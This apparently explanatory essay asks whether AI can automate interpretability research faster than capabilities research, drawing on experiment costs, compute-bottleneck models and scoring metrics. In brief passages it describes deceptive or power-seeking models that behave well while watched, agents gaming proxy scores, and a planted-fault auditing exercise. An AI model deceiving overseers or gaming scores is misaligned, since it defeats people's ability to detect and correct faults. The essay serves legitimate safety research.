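# Is interpretability research easier for AI to automate than capabilities research?

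## What would it mean for interpretability research to be automated first?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Capabilities research makes AI models more able, or cheaper to train and run, through better training methods, data and agent software. AI systems now do part of the work in both fields. Some researchers expect interpretability to be one of the first kinds of research that AI can do almost alone, because its experiments run on computers, give quick feedback and produce results that a program can score. If AI sped up interpretability well before capabilities research, people might learn to inspect AI models before those models became much more powerful. But capabilities research has many of the same features, so interpretability may not be automated first.

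Interpretability exists as a field because nobody writes an AI model line by line. Developers start with a neural network, a program made up mostly of large tables of numbers, then use a training process to adjust those numbers until the outputs improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares this to growing a plant. Developers choose the conditions, but they can't predict the exact structure that emerges. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable models, so even the people who make these systems lack this understanding.

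### Two small experiments

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", even a small one will predict "Mary". A standard exercise in interpretability is to find the parts of the model that do this. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers often practise on, has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Researchers run the model on a few hundred such sentences and record how strongly it favours the right name over the wrong one. Then they switch off one head and run the sentences again. If the preference drops sharply, that head matters for the task. If it barely changes, the head is probably irrelevant, although sometimes another head compensates and hides the effect. Repeating this for every head gives a rough map of the circuit, which is the group of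 parts that together perform the task.

Capabilities progress can add to the amount that interpretability has to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) describes an experiment by Curt Tigges and coauthors that used ablation, which means removing or disabling part of a model to see what changes. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they kept only the most active neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, and set the rest to zero. In one model, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the blocks that the model had selected for that token, and left one always-active block alone. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its loss from rising by more than that. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9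 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold.

A small capabilities experiment looks much like this from the outside. Researchers fix an amount of training text and computing time and train a small model with the usual recipe. They train a second copy with one thing changed, perhaps the schedule that sets how much each training step changes the network's weights. Then they compare the two models' test loss, the loss on text that neither model saw in training. If the new recipe lowers the test loss by more than it varies by chance between runs of the old recipe, they try the new recipe on a larger model, where many small gains disappear.

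Capabilities and interpretability experiments both produce a number, which may be a loss in either case. A lower test loss is already close to what the capabilities researcher wanted, whereas a rise in loss after an ablation shows only that the ablated part matters. The interpretability researcher still has to find out what that part does.

### Features, faithfulness and research agents

It is hard to find out what part of a network does when that part seems to do several unrelated things. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons in language models seemed to represent a jumble of different concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

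The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this. It is a second, simpler network that splits the first network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. In the basic version, it turns a list of neuron activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list as x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

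‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises having many features active, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one concept a person can recognise. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. People can't label that many features, so an AI system reads examples of what activates each one and writes the label. This part of interpretability was therefore automated before anyone had agents that could run a whole project.

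Some researchers no longer think the second network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, would rather have agents study the network directly by running many experiments. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested plain neurons on practical safety tasks. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If this line of work holds up, an agent could often skip training an SAE and checking its accuracy, which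 would make interpretability somewhat easier to automate.

An explanation of any unit can be plausible but wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation the model performs. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that fires most strongly on text about the Titanic. The neuron also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the natural label, "Titanic neuron", captures only part of what it does. Ablation can catch some errors of this kind. If disabling the neuron has no effect on what the model writes about the Titanic, something is wrong with the explanation. But ablation can't establish that the verbal description is right.

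A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments with little human help. *Mechanist* (2026) describes one for interpretability. A central program passes the work between four agents. One generates hypotheses, one turns each hypothesis into an experiment and runs it, one verifies the results and one decides what to try next. The experiment agent has a library of 32 interpretability methods. A person sets the research objective at the start and can guide later rounds, so people can still choose the research question.

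Agents make the most of their speed when they can improve against an automatic score, a number that measures a research result without human judgment. Test loss is one example. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, use a more demanding score. They ask agents to invent a training method and measure what fraction of a recent human method's gain the invention achieves. Most scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the researcher wants, and an agent that works hard on a proxy may raise the score without getting closer to the goal. A held-out task, which researchers keep from the agent during development, gives some protection.

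*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) combines all of these pieces. Its agents look for training methods that make a model less prone to a known fault such as deception. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, reads the scores on public safety tests and tries again. A method's main score is the fraction it closes of the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The researchers then check the best methods on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. This loop is a good example of what people have in mind when they talk about automating interpretability or capabilities research, though the work itself is neither.

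### The case for early automation

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan calls mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of its experiments need only a model and some computing power. Many of its claims can be tested causally, since a researcher who thinks a part of the model does something can ablate that part and see what changes. Many toolkits already exist, so an agent doesn't have to build its own first. Tan adds that general-purpose coding agents can already search for a circuit when told to, without any special preparation.

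This is a strong case compared with most sciences. A biologist who wants to know what a gene does may wait weeks for cells to grow, and can't restore an organism to its exact state before the experiment. An interpretability researcher can copy the model, damage the copy and start again. Amodei makes a similar point to neuroscientists, telling them that data on artificial networks is much easier to collect than data on brains. He also thinks researchers can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources. That would leave the field less exposed to a compute bottleneck, in which the processing power available for experiments limits progress and adding thousands of AI researchers mostly lengthens the wait for machines.

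The point about tools is weaker than it looks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how developers can package interpretability methods as tools for agents to call. But it also reports that current tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, have not given agents clear gains. An agent with a toolkit can run experiments, but it may not learn more from them than it could by questioning the model and reading its answers.

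Tan also sees a limit, and thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. Tan's group built an agent to check research for this reason, and *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

### Why the order matters

In a 2025 essay, Amodei explains why it matters which field is automated first. He worries that training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Watching the model's behaviour would not reliably reveal this, because a deceptive model would behave well while people were watching. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that would have a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie, weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and other faults.

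In April 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would be able to reliably diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He concluded that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence and, on these estimates, might lose by several years. Partial progress would still help, since each advance lets people find more faults. In one Anthropic exercise, a team deliberately planted a fault in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei's proposals for winning the race were mostly about people and politics: more researchers, more openness from companies about their safety practices, and export controls on chips, which might give democratic countries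 a lead of a year or two to use for interpretability.

Automation could help much more than any of these, but it can help capabilities research as well as interpretability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He warns that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and calls for companies to slow the improvement of capabilities. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the bad case, in which huge numbers of fast, capable AI workers push capabilities forward while safety research can't use them and moves only as fast as its human researchers.

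A head start for interpretability is a period in which AI speeds up interpretability research substantially more than capabilities research. A field's speed-up is its progress per year with AI help divided by its progress per year without it.

### The parity objection

Tan's argument compares interpretability with research in general. The race is with capabilities research in particular, and there the argument runs into a problem:

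1. AI can automate a field early if the field's experiments run on a computer, its claims are testable by intervention, its feedback is quick, its tools exist and its results can have automatic scores.
2. Interpretability research has these features.
3. So AI can automate interpretability research early, compared with most fields.
4. Capabilities research has the same features, to at least the same degree.
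5. A feature that two fields share to the same degree gives no reason to expect AI to automate one before the other, and a feature that one field has to a greater degree favours that field.
6. So these features give no reason to expect a head start for interpretability.

This conclusion is an objection only to people who use Tan's reasons to argue that interpretability will be automated before capabilities research. Tan doesn't claim this, and only recommends interpretability as a good place to try out research agents. AI could still automate interpretability, and interpretability could still get a head start for another reason, such as a company giving its interpretability team far more AI labour than its other teams.

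The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is an empirical claim. It is somewhat plausible from the start, because training a model is as digital as analyzing one, and changing one ingredient of a training recipe is a causal test that machine learning researchers also call an ablation. Chen and colleagues say their own problem suits automated researchers partly because success is measurable, which suggests that the features in premise 1 are common across research on AI models. To defend a head start for interpretability, one would have to find a feature it has to a greater degree, such as cheaper experiments or shorter tasks, and show that this outweighs any features that make capabilities research easier to automate.

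### Automatable, earlier, early enough

Much of the disagreement comes from running three claims together.

The claim that interpretability is automatable means that research agents can do most of the field's work with little human help. Researchers can test this by giving agents interpretability problems and examining what they produce. Progress in capabilities research is irrelevant to the claim.

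Interpretability is *automatable earlier* if, for some period, AI speeds it up substantially more than it speeds up capabilities research. This is a comparison, so no result about interpretability alone can establish it. Some forecasts go the other way. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner expects most areas of capabilities research to reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does.

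*Interpretability is automatable early enough.* It becomes good enough to find the dangerous faults in a model before models with such faults can do great harm. This depends on how far each field still has to go as well as on how fast it moves. Suppose that interpretability needs D₁ more years of unaided work to reach that point, that capabilities research needs D₂ years to reach dangerous models, and that AI speeds up the fields by constant factors S₁ and S₂. Interpretability arrives in time only if

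D₁/S₁ < D₂/S₂, or equivalently S₁/S₂ > D₁/D₂

Suppose interpretability would take five years, the optimistic end of Amodei's 2025 range, and powerful AI would take two. For its results to come first, interpretability research would need a speed-up more than two and a half times that of capabilities research. This is only a rough calculation, because real speed-ups would change from year to year.

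Interpretability research could also be automated early enough without a head start, if something else holds capabilities back. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, takes some comfort that difficulties in evaluating AI's work can slow the automation of capabilities research too, and that the economic value of automation gives many people a reason to solve them. But he notes that the solutions might come too late, after AI-driven progress has used up much of the time that safety research needed. A deliberate slowdown would also give interpretability more time. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and thinks that making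 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI's help on the safety research.

How much interpretability is enough can also change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. A narrower goal may take fewer years and be easier to hand to an agent. But one of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning,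 so tools for looking inside them are also needed sooner.

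## Are capabilities experiments as digital, fast and cheap as interpretability experiments?

Interpretability and capabilities experiments are both fully digital, so being digital doesn't make interpretability easier to automate. Differences in speed and price could, because both vary enormously within each field.

### What one experiment takes

Published prices are incomplete, so some of the figures below are rough calculations. They assume a high-end AI processor that performs 400 trillion arithmetic operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the price that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses in its accounts. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for every token, and training takes about six.

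GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Ablating the heads one at a time, and running 300 sentences of 20 tokens for each head, takes a little over 200 trillion operations, or about half a second of arithmetic. Loading the model and moving data might bring the total to a minute, and the experiment would cost a few cents.

Some capabilities experiments are as quick as interpretability experiments. For example, an engineer can try to cut the cost of training by rewriting a kernel, a small program that performs one of the heavy calculations on the processor. Checking that the new version gives the same answers and timing it often takes seconds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 percent. On one kernel task,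 the speedup achieved by Anthropic's Claude rose from about 3 times to 52 times in under a year, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026).

Training a whole model can also be quick if the model is small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants compete to find the fastest recipe for training a model about the size of GPT-2 small until its loss on unseen text falls to a fixed level. They all use eight processors of the same type. The starting recipe took 45 minutes, but by January 2025 the record was under three minutes, so a run cost less than a dollar. Results vary by chance, so confirming a new record takes several runs, but an agent could still test hundreds of changes in a day.

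Post-training, which shapes a model's skills and behaviour after it has learned to predict text, varies much more in scale. Each 30-minute training run by Chen and colleagues' agents used about a dollar's worth of computing. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports that training the reasoning model R1 took about 80 hours on 512 processors.

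Training an SAE falls between these. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) trained its smaller SAEs on about 4 billion tokens each. One SAE for a model with 2.6 billion parameters takes about 15 processor-hours, mostly spent running the model to collect its internal activity. But the project trained hundreds of SAEs, some of them on a larger model, and in total used more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020.

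Circuit tracing on a large commercial model is held up by human reading time rather than by computing time. Anthropic's researchers first train a more readable substitute for parts of the model. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features influenced which others, and test the graph by changing features inside the original model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the human effort at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. People spent that time reading the graph, so an agent that could read graphs reliably would save most of it.

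Full pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is far slower and more expensive than other capabilities experiments. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) reports that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million processor-hours, on 2,048 processors for almost two months. That figure excludes the earlier research and the experiments on design and data. V3 was also cheap for a model of its class. By comparison, OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

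| Experiment | Field | Time | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating every head in GPT-2 small | Interpretability | Up to a minute | A few cents |
| Testing one faster kernel | Capabilities | Seconds to minutes | Cents |
| One NanoGPT speedrun | Capabilities | Under 3 minutes on 8 processors | $0.80 |
| Post-training a small model | Either, or safety | 30 minutes on 1 processor | $1 |
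| Training one small SAE | Interpretability | 15 hours on 1 processor | $30 |
| Tracing a circuit for one prompt | Interpretability | A few hours of reading | Small, once the substitute model exists |
| Post-training DeepSeek's R1 | Capabilities | 80 hours on 512 processors | $80,000 |
| Training the Gemma Scope SAEs | Interpretability | Many runs in parallel | $90,000 |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | Capabilities | Almost 2 months on 2,048 processors | $5.3 million |

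These figures are accurate to within a factor of a few at best, but the gaps between them are much larger. Among experiments that cost less than about a hundred dollars, the two fields are hard to tell apart. An agent improving kernels, small training recipes or post-training methods gets results about as fast as one running ablations, and sometimes faster than one training SAEs. Pretraining is the main exception, since a company that needed a full run like DeepSeek's to test each idea could test fewer than seven ideas a year on that set of processors.

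### From small models to large ones

Pretraining researchers rarely test an idea with a full training run, so how quickly they can work depends on how much they can trust results from small models.

Whitfill and Wu include this in their model of AI research. They write the number of useful experiments a company can run as

E = x · K_res / K_train

where K_res is the computing power available for research, K_train is the amount that goes into training the company's leading models, and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If K_res and K_train are equal, the company can afford one full-size experiment. If results at a thousandth of the size carry over accurately, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand useful experiments for the same money.

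The best public demonstration of extrapolation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But that forecast concerned one training recipe. Choosing between recipes is harder, because an improvement can grow or shrink as models get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the benefit of some innovations depends heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues removed key innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with scale.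 An agent that compared the two designs only on very small models would have missed most of that advantage. Training at several sizes and following the trend would help, but it takes more compute and the trend may not continue.

Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes the same difficulty from inside a company. Air Street Press reports that the team runs experiments to reduce uncertainty before Anthropic commits compute to a big training run. Too many things change at once for controlled experiments to be easy, and Moskovitz considers it very important to know what a result doesn't show.

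Interpretability also has trouble transferring from small models to large ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. The methods still found the small group of components that mattered for the answer, but explaining those components was harder. Some attention heads seemed to track an option's place in the list, such as second or third. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, that explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

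So the methods carried over better than the explanations. In larger Gemma models, inneratom-ai measured more neurons per token, which suggests that larger models also have more to explain. An explanation checked on one model may fail on its successor, whereas a company can often reuse a better training recipe.

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage here because they can experiment directly on a large model once somebody has trained it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so running the 6,000 tokens from the GPT-2 example through it takes about 440 trillion operations, or roughly one second of processor time. Repeating the run with each of V3's 7,808 attention heads switched off in turn would take about two and a half processor-hours and cost $5, or $50 at a tenth of the assumed efficiency. Holding the model in memory would require more than eight processors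 of the kind DeepSeek used, but the researcher could rent them for an afternoon.

Pretraining V3 took about seven billion times as much compute as one of those ablations. A bigger model wouldn't change this ratio much, because running a model on a given text and training it on that text both take compute in proportion to the number of parameters it uses. A pretraining researcher can't find out what a new recipe does to a full-size model without training one.

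### The compute bottleneck

Suppose a company now has a hundred times as many researchers, because most of them are AI systems, but no more processors for their experiments. How much faster research goes depends on how well extra thought can stand in for extra experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output per year, L is research labour and C is compute. If L, C and Y all start at 1, then a is the weight on labour. It also equals labour's share of the research budget if the company divides the budget to get the most research for its money. The number r sets how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. They are complements when σ is below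 1, and the scarcer input then limits research output.

Take r = −1, so that σ = 0.5. Labour rises to 100 and compute stays at 1. If a = 0.5,

Y = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1 / 0.505 ≈ 2

A hundredfold increase in labour only doubles output. If a = 0.8,

Y = 1 / (0.8/100 + 0.2) = 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8

More labour would barely help in either case. As L grows without limit, Y approaches 1/(1 − a), which is 2 in the first calculation and 5 in the second. Ten times the labour already achieves most of that gain, increasing Y 1.8-fold and 3.6-fold.

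Other values of σ give very different answers to the same hundredfold increase:

| σ | Output if a = 0.5 | Output if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 71 |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How much a company increases its compute per employee in response shows how far it can substitute compute for labour, rather than needing the two together. Whitfill and Wu estimated this response from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

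They estimated σ in two ways. Using raw compute, they got 2.58, which would mean labour could replace compute quite easily. They then used the number of near-frontier experiments, given by the expression for E above, on the grounds that larger leading models need larger tests, and got −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

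These are the top and bottom ends of the table, so the study does little to settle the question. The raw-compute version has better data, but its estimate changed when the size of the leading models was added to the calculation, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. The other version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

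The value of σ matters a lot for what happens when AI improves the algorithms that later AI systems run on. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms A grows at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

F is the research effort that labour and compute produce together, θ sets the overall pace, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for parallel researchers duplicating each other's work. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F has an upper limit. Runaway growth then requires φ to be above 1, in which case human researchers alone could have started it, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway growth only requires φ + λ to exceed 1. They consider this possible, though the evidence is mixed.

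Better algorithms don't obviously ease the limit either. They let experiments use less compute, but they also let a company get more from its leading training runs, so the ratio K_res / K_train stays the same in Whitfill and Wu's second version. An increase in x would help. If AIs became much better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the same processors would yield a larger number of useful experiments.

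Later work has mostly added to the list of possible limits without settling on a value for σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates experimental compute from the inference compute that AI researchers run on, and counts human labour and training compute as further possible bottlenecks. Giving agents more inference compute is less valuable if people still have to do some of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of its model, so the model can't be used to work out when a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think compute bottlenecks could dampen the acceleration but that some speed-up is still plausible.

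Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. High compute needs came up in the interviews as something that might limit agents in practice, especially agents that run their own experiments.

The newest evidence suggests that the limit hasn't stopped progress so far. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more.

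This is evidence against a tight limit at present, but a doubling fits several rows of the table. It could be the start of a steep climb or close to the ceiling for σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Fixed compute is also a pessimistic assumption for a company that keeps buying processors. If compute triples while labour rises a hundredfold, output in the same case (r = −1) rises 5.8-fold. Tripling compute alone would raise it 1.5-fold, so the extra labour multiplies output by almost 4, compared with 2 when compute is fixed.

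### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its own progress that are hard to reconcile. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report that Google published with the model of that name in October, concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in late November that the use of AI systems to help build their successors had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also cites figures from the October report. AI was writing more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance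 or contributions.

Kavukcuoglu also gave a more ordinary explanation in the interview. According to the Arabic version, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), he said that the lab hadn't become good overnight but had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, and that those bets were paying off one by one. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that he said on the lab's own podcast that month that agents already controlled part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models, but that the lab was still far from a full cycle of self-improvement without people. Google hasn't disclosed how much compute the agents control or how much of the gain came from them.

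The two accounts could both be true. AI can contribute to a model's gains by doing work that people used to do, but this won't shorten the whole process much if it still has to wait for human review or processors. The lab may also have changed between the October assessment and the later releases. The October finding still deserves more weight, because it came from an assessment of this exact question, while the November remark was a broad answer, given without numbers, in an interview about the company's comeback.

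Neither account identifies compute as the cause. The 88 percent figure is at least as much evidence of a shortage of human attention as of a shortage of compute. Still, compute is scarce even at a company that makes its own AI chips. Morris reports that part of Kavukcuoglu's job is to help settle disputes over the chips.

### Is frontier interpretability just as hungry?

Interpretability could get a head start if pretraining research runs short of compute and interpretability doesn't. A sceptic could reply that this compares small interpretability projects with large capabilities projects, and that explaining the most advanced models also takes a lot of compute.

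Interpretability experiments can also require a lot of compute and storage. Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took about as much compute as post-training R1, even though they covered models that were small by 2024 standards. When Google DeepMind made a new set for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025, it stored about 110 petabytes of data. A developer that wants SAEs for each new model has to repeat this process every time. Some other interpretability experiments, such as exercises with planted faults, also require training.

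But much interpretability work doesn't require SAEs. Ablations take little compute even on a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, and Shone and Dunlap's steering results suggest that plain neurons can sometimes replace an SAE. The most compute-intensive part of frontier interpretability is often done once and reused in many later experiments, whereas in pretraining research each new full-size test requires another large amount of compute.

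Interpretability probably depends less on compute than pretraining research does. Suppose the weight on labour, a, is 0.8 for interpretability and 0.5 for capabilities research, with r = −1 for both. With a hundred times the labour and the same compute, interpretability speeds up 4.8-fold and capabilities research 2-fold, a ratio of 2.4. That advantage is substantial, but slightly less than the factor of 2.5 needed in the earlier example with Amodei's dates. Its size depends on the weights, which nobody has measured.

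Interpretability's advantage also shrinks once capabilities researchers shift to work that needs less compute. Agents that can't get processors for pretraining experiments can work on faster kernels, post-training and agent software, where many experiments take as little compute as an ablation. Progress in those areas also makes AI more capable, so a bottleneck in pretraining would slow only part of capabilities research.

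How companies divide their compute may matter as much as the cost of an experiment. Interpretability teams inside AI companies usually share processors with the other teams and with the AI systems that supply the extra labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a developer divides its compute to maximise research output, as a profit-seeking company would. If interpretability lost half its compute to capabilities teams, its 4.8-fold speed-up would fall to about 2.5-fold, while doubling its compute would raise the speed-up to about 9-fold. If interpretability starts with a small share of a company's processors, doubling that share would take very little compute from the capabilities teams.

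## How could an interpretability result be scored automatically?

Capabilities researchers can usually score a result with an existing metric, such as a training recipe's test loss, a model's accuracy on a benchmark, or a kernel's running time. Interpretability researchers have to construct their own metric. Suppose an agent reports that one attention head in GPT-2 small finds the name that appears only once in the sentence about Mary and John. No program can check that claim directly, because a trained network doesn't come with a description of what its parts do. A program can only test something that should follow from the claim, such as how the model behaves when that head is removed. Researchers have proposed several such tests, but a poor explanation can pass any one of them.

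### Scores for circuits

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(whole model) − F(nothing))

F is performance on the task, for example how much more strongly the model predicts "Mary" than "John". In an invented example, F is 3.0 for the whole model, 0.2 with every part ablated and 2.6 with only the circuit left. The circuit then scores (2.6 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2), or about 86 percent.

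That percentage depends heavily on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Zeros can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, so many researchers insert each part's average activity instead. If they average over sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average still carries some useful information, since all of those sentences call for a name at the end. Averaging over ordinary text avoids this problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes results under this stricter rule in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In causal scrubbing, an even stricter test, researchers replace an activation with one from a different input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

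A circuit that includes the whole model is perfectly faithful, so researchers also count the parts and compare circuits by size at a fixed level of accuracy. Progress on this measure has been fast. The circuit that researchers published in 2022 for the Mary-and-John task had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it didn't cover the neurons. Gao reports that the OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often few enough for a person to understand in a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model.

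A circuit's size and faithfulness are both measured on a particular set of test sentences. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asks whether researchers might one day be able to explain every small region of the data and still have no explanation of the model as a whole. A program that averaged circuit scores over many narrow tasks would give that set of explanations a perfect score.

### Scores for features

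A program can score a label for a single neuron or SAE feature. An AI system is shown only the label, such as "mentions of the Titanic", and predicts how active the neuron is at each token in new text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. This takes little compute and no human judgment, but a partly correct label can score well. A few very strong activations on Titanic text may dominate the correlation, so the score drops little if the label misses the neuron's weaker responses to other voyages and to steam engines. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the neuron.

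Gao favours a harder version, in which researchers replace the model's real activations with the guessed ones and measure how much worse the model performs. Errors on weak activations then count whenever the model relies on those activations.

Researchers who build SAEs usually report how accurately the SAE rebuilds the model's activity for a given number of active features. A common measure of accuracy is

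loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activity at one layer, and L_removed is its loss when zeros replace that activity. With invented values of 2.0, 2.3 and 12, the SAE recovers 97 percent of the loss. Even with this high score, the increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.3 is equivalent to training the model with about 80 times less compute, according to the scaling curve that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla.

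In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq estimated that inserting even one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Gao replied that loss recovered gives misleadingly big numbers, and suggested also judging SAEs by how well people can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that the conversion into compute was hard to do well, and that the field didn't know how to evaluate an SAE.

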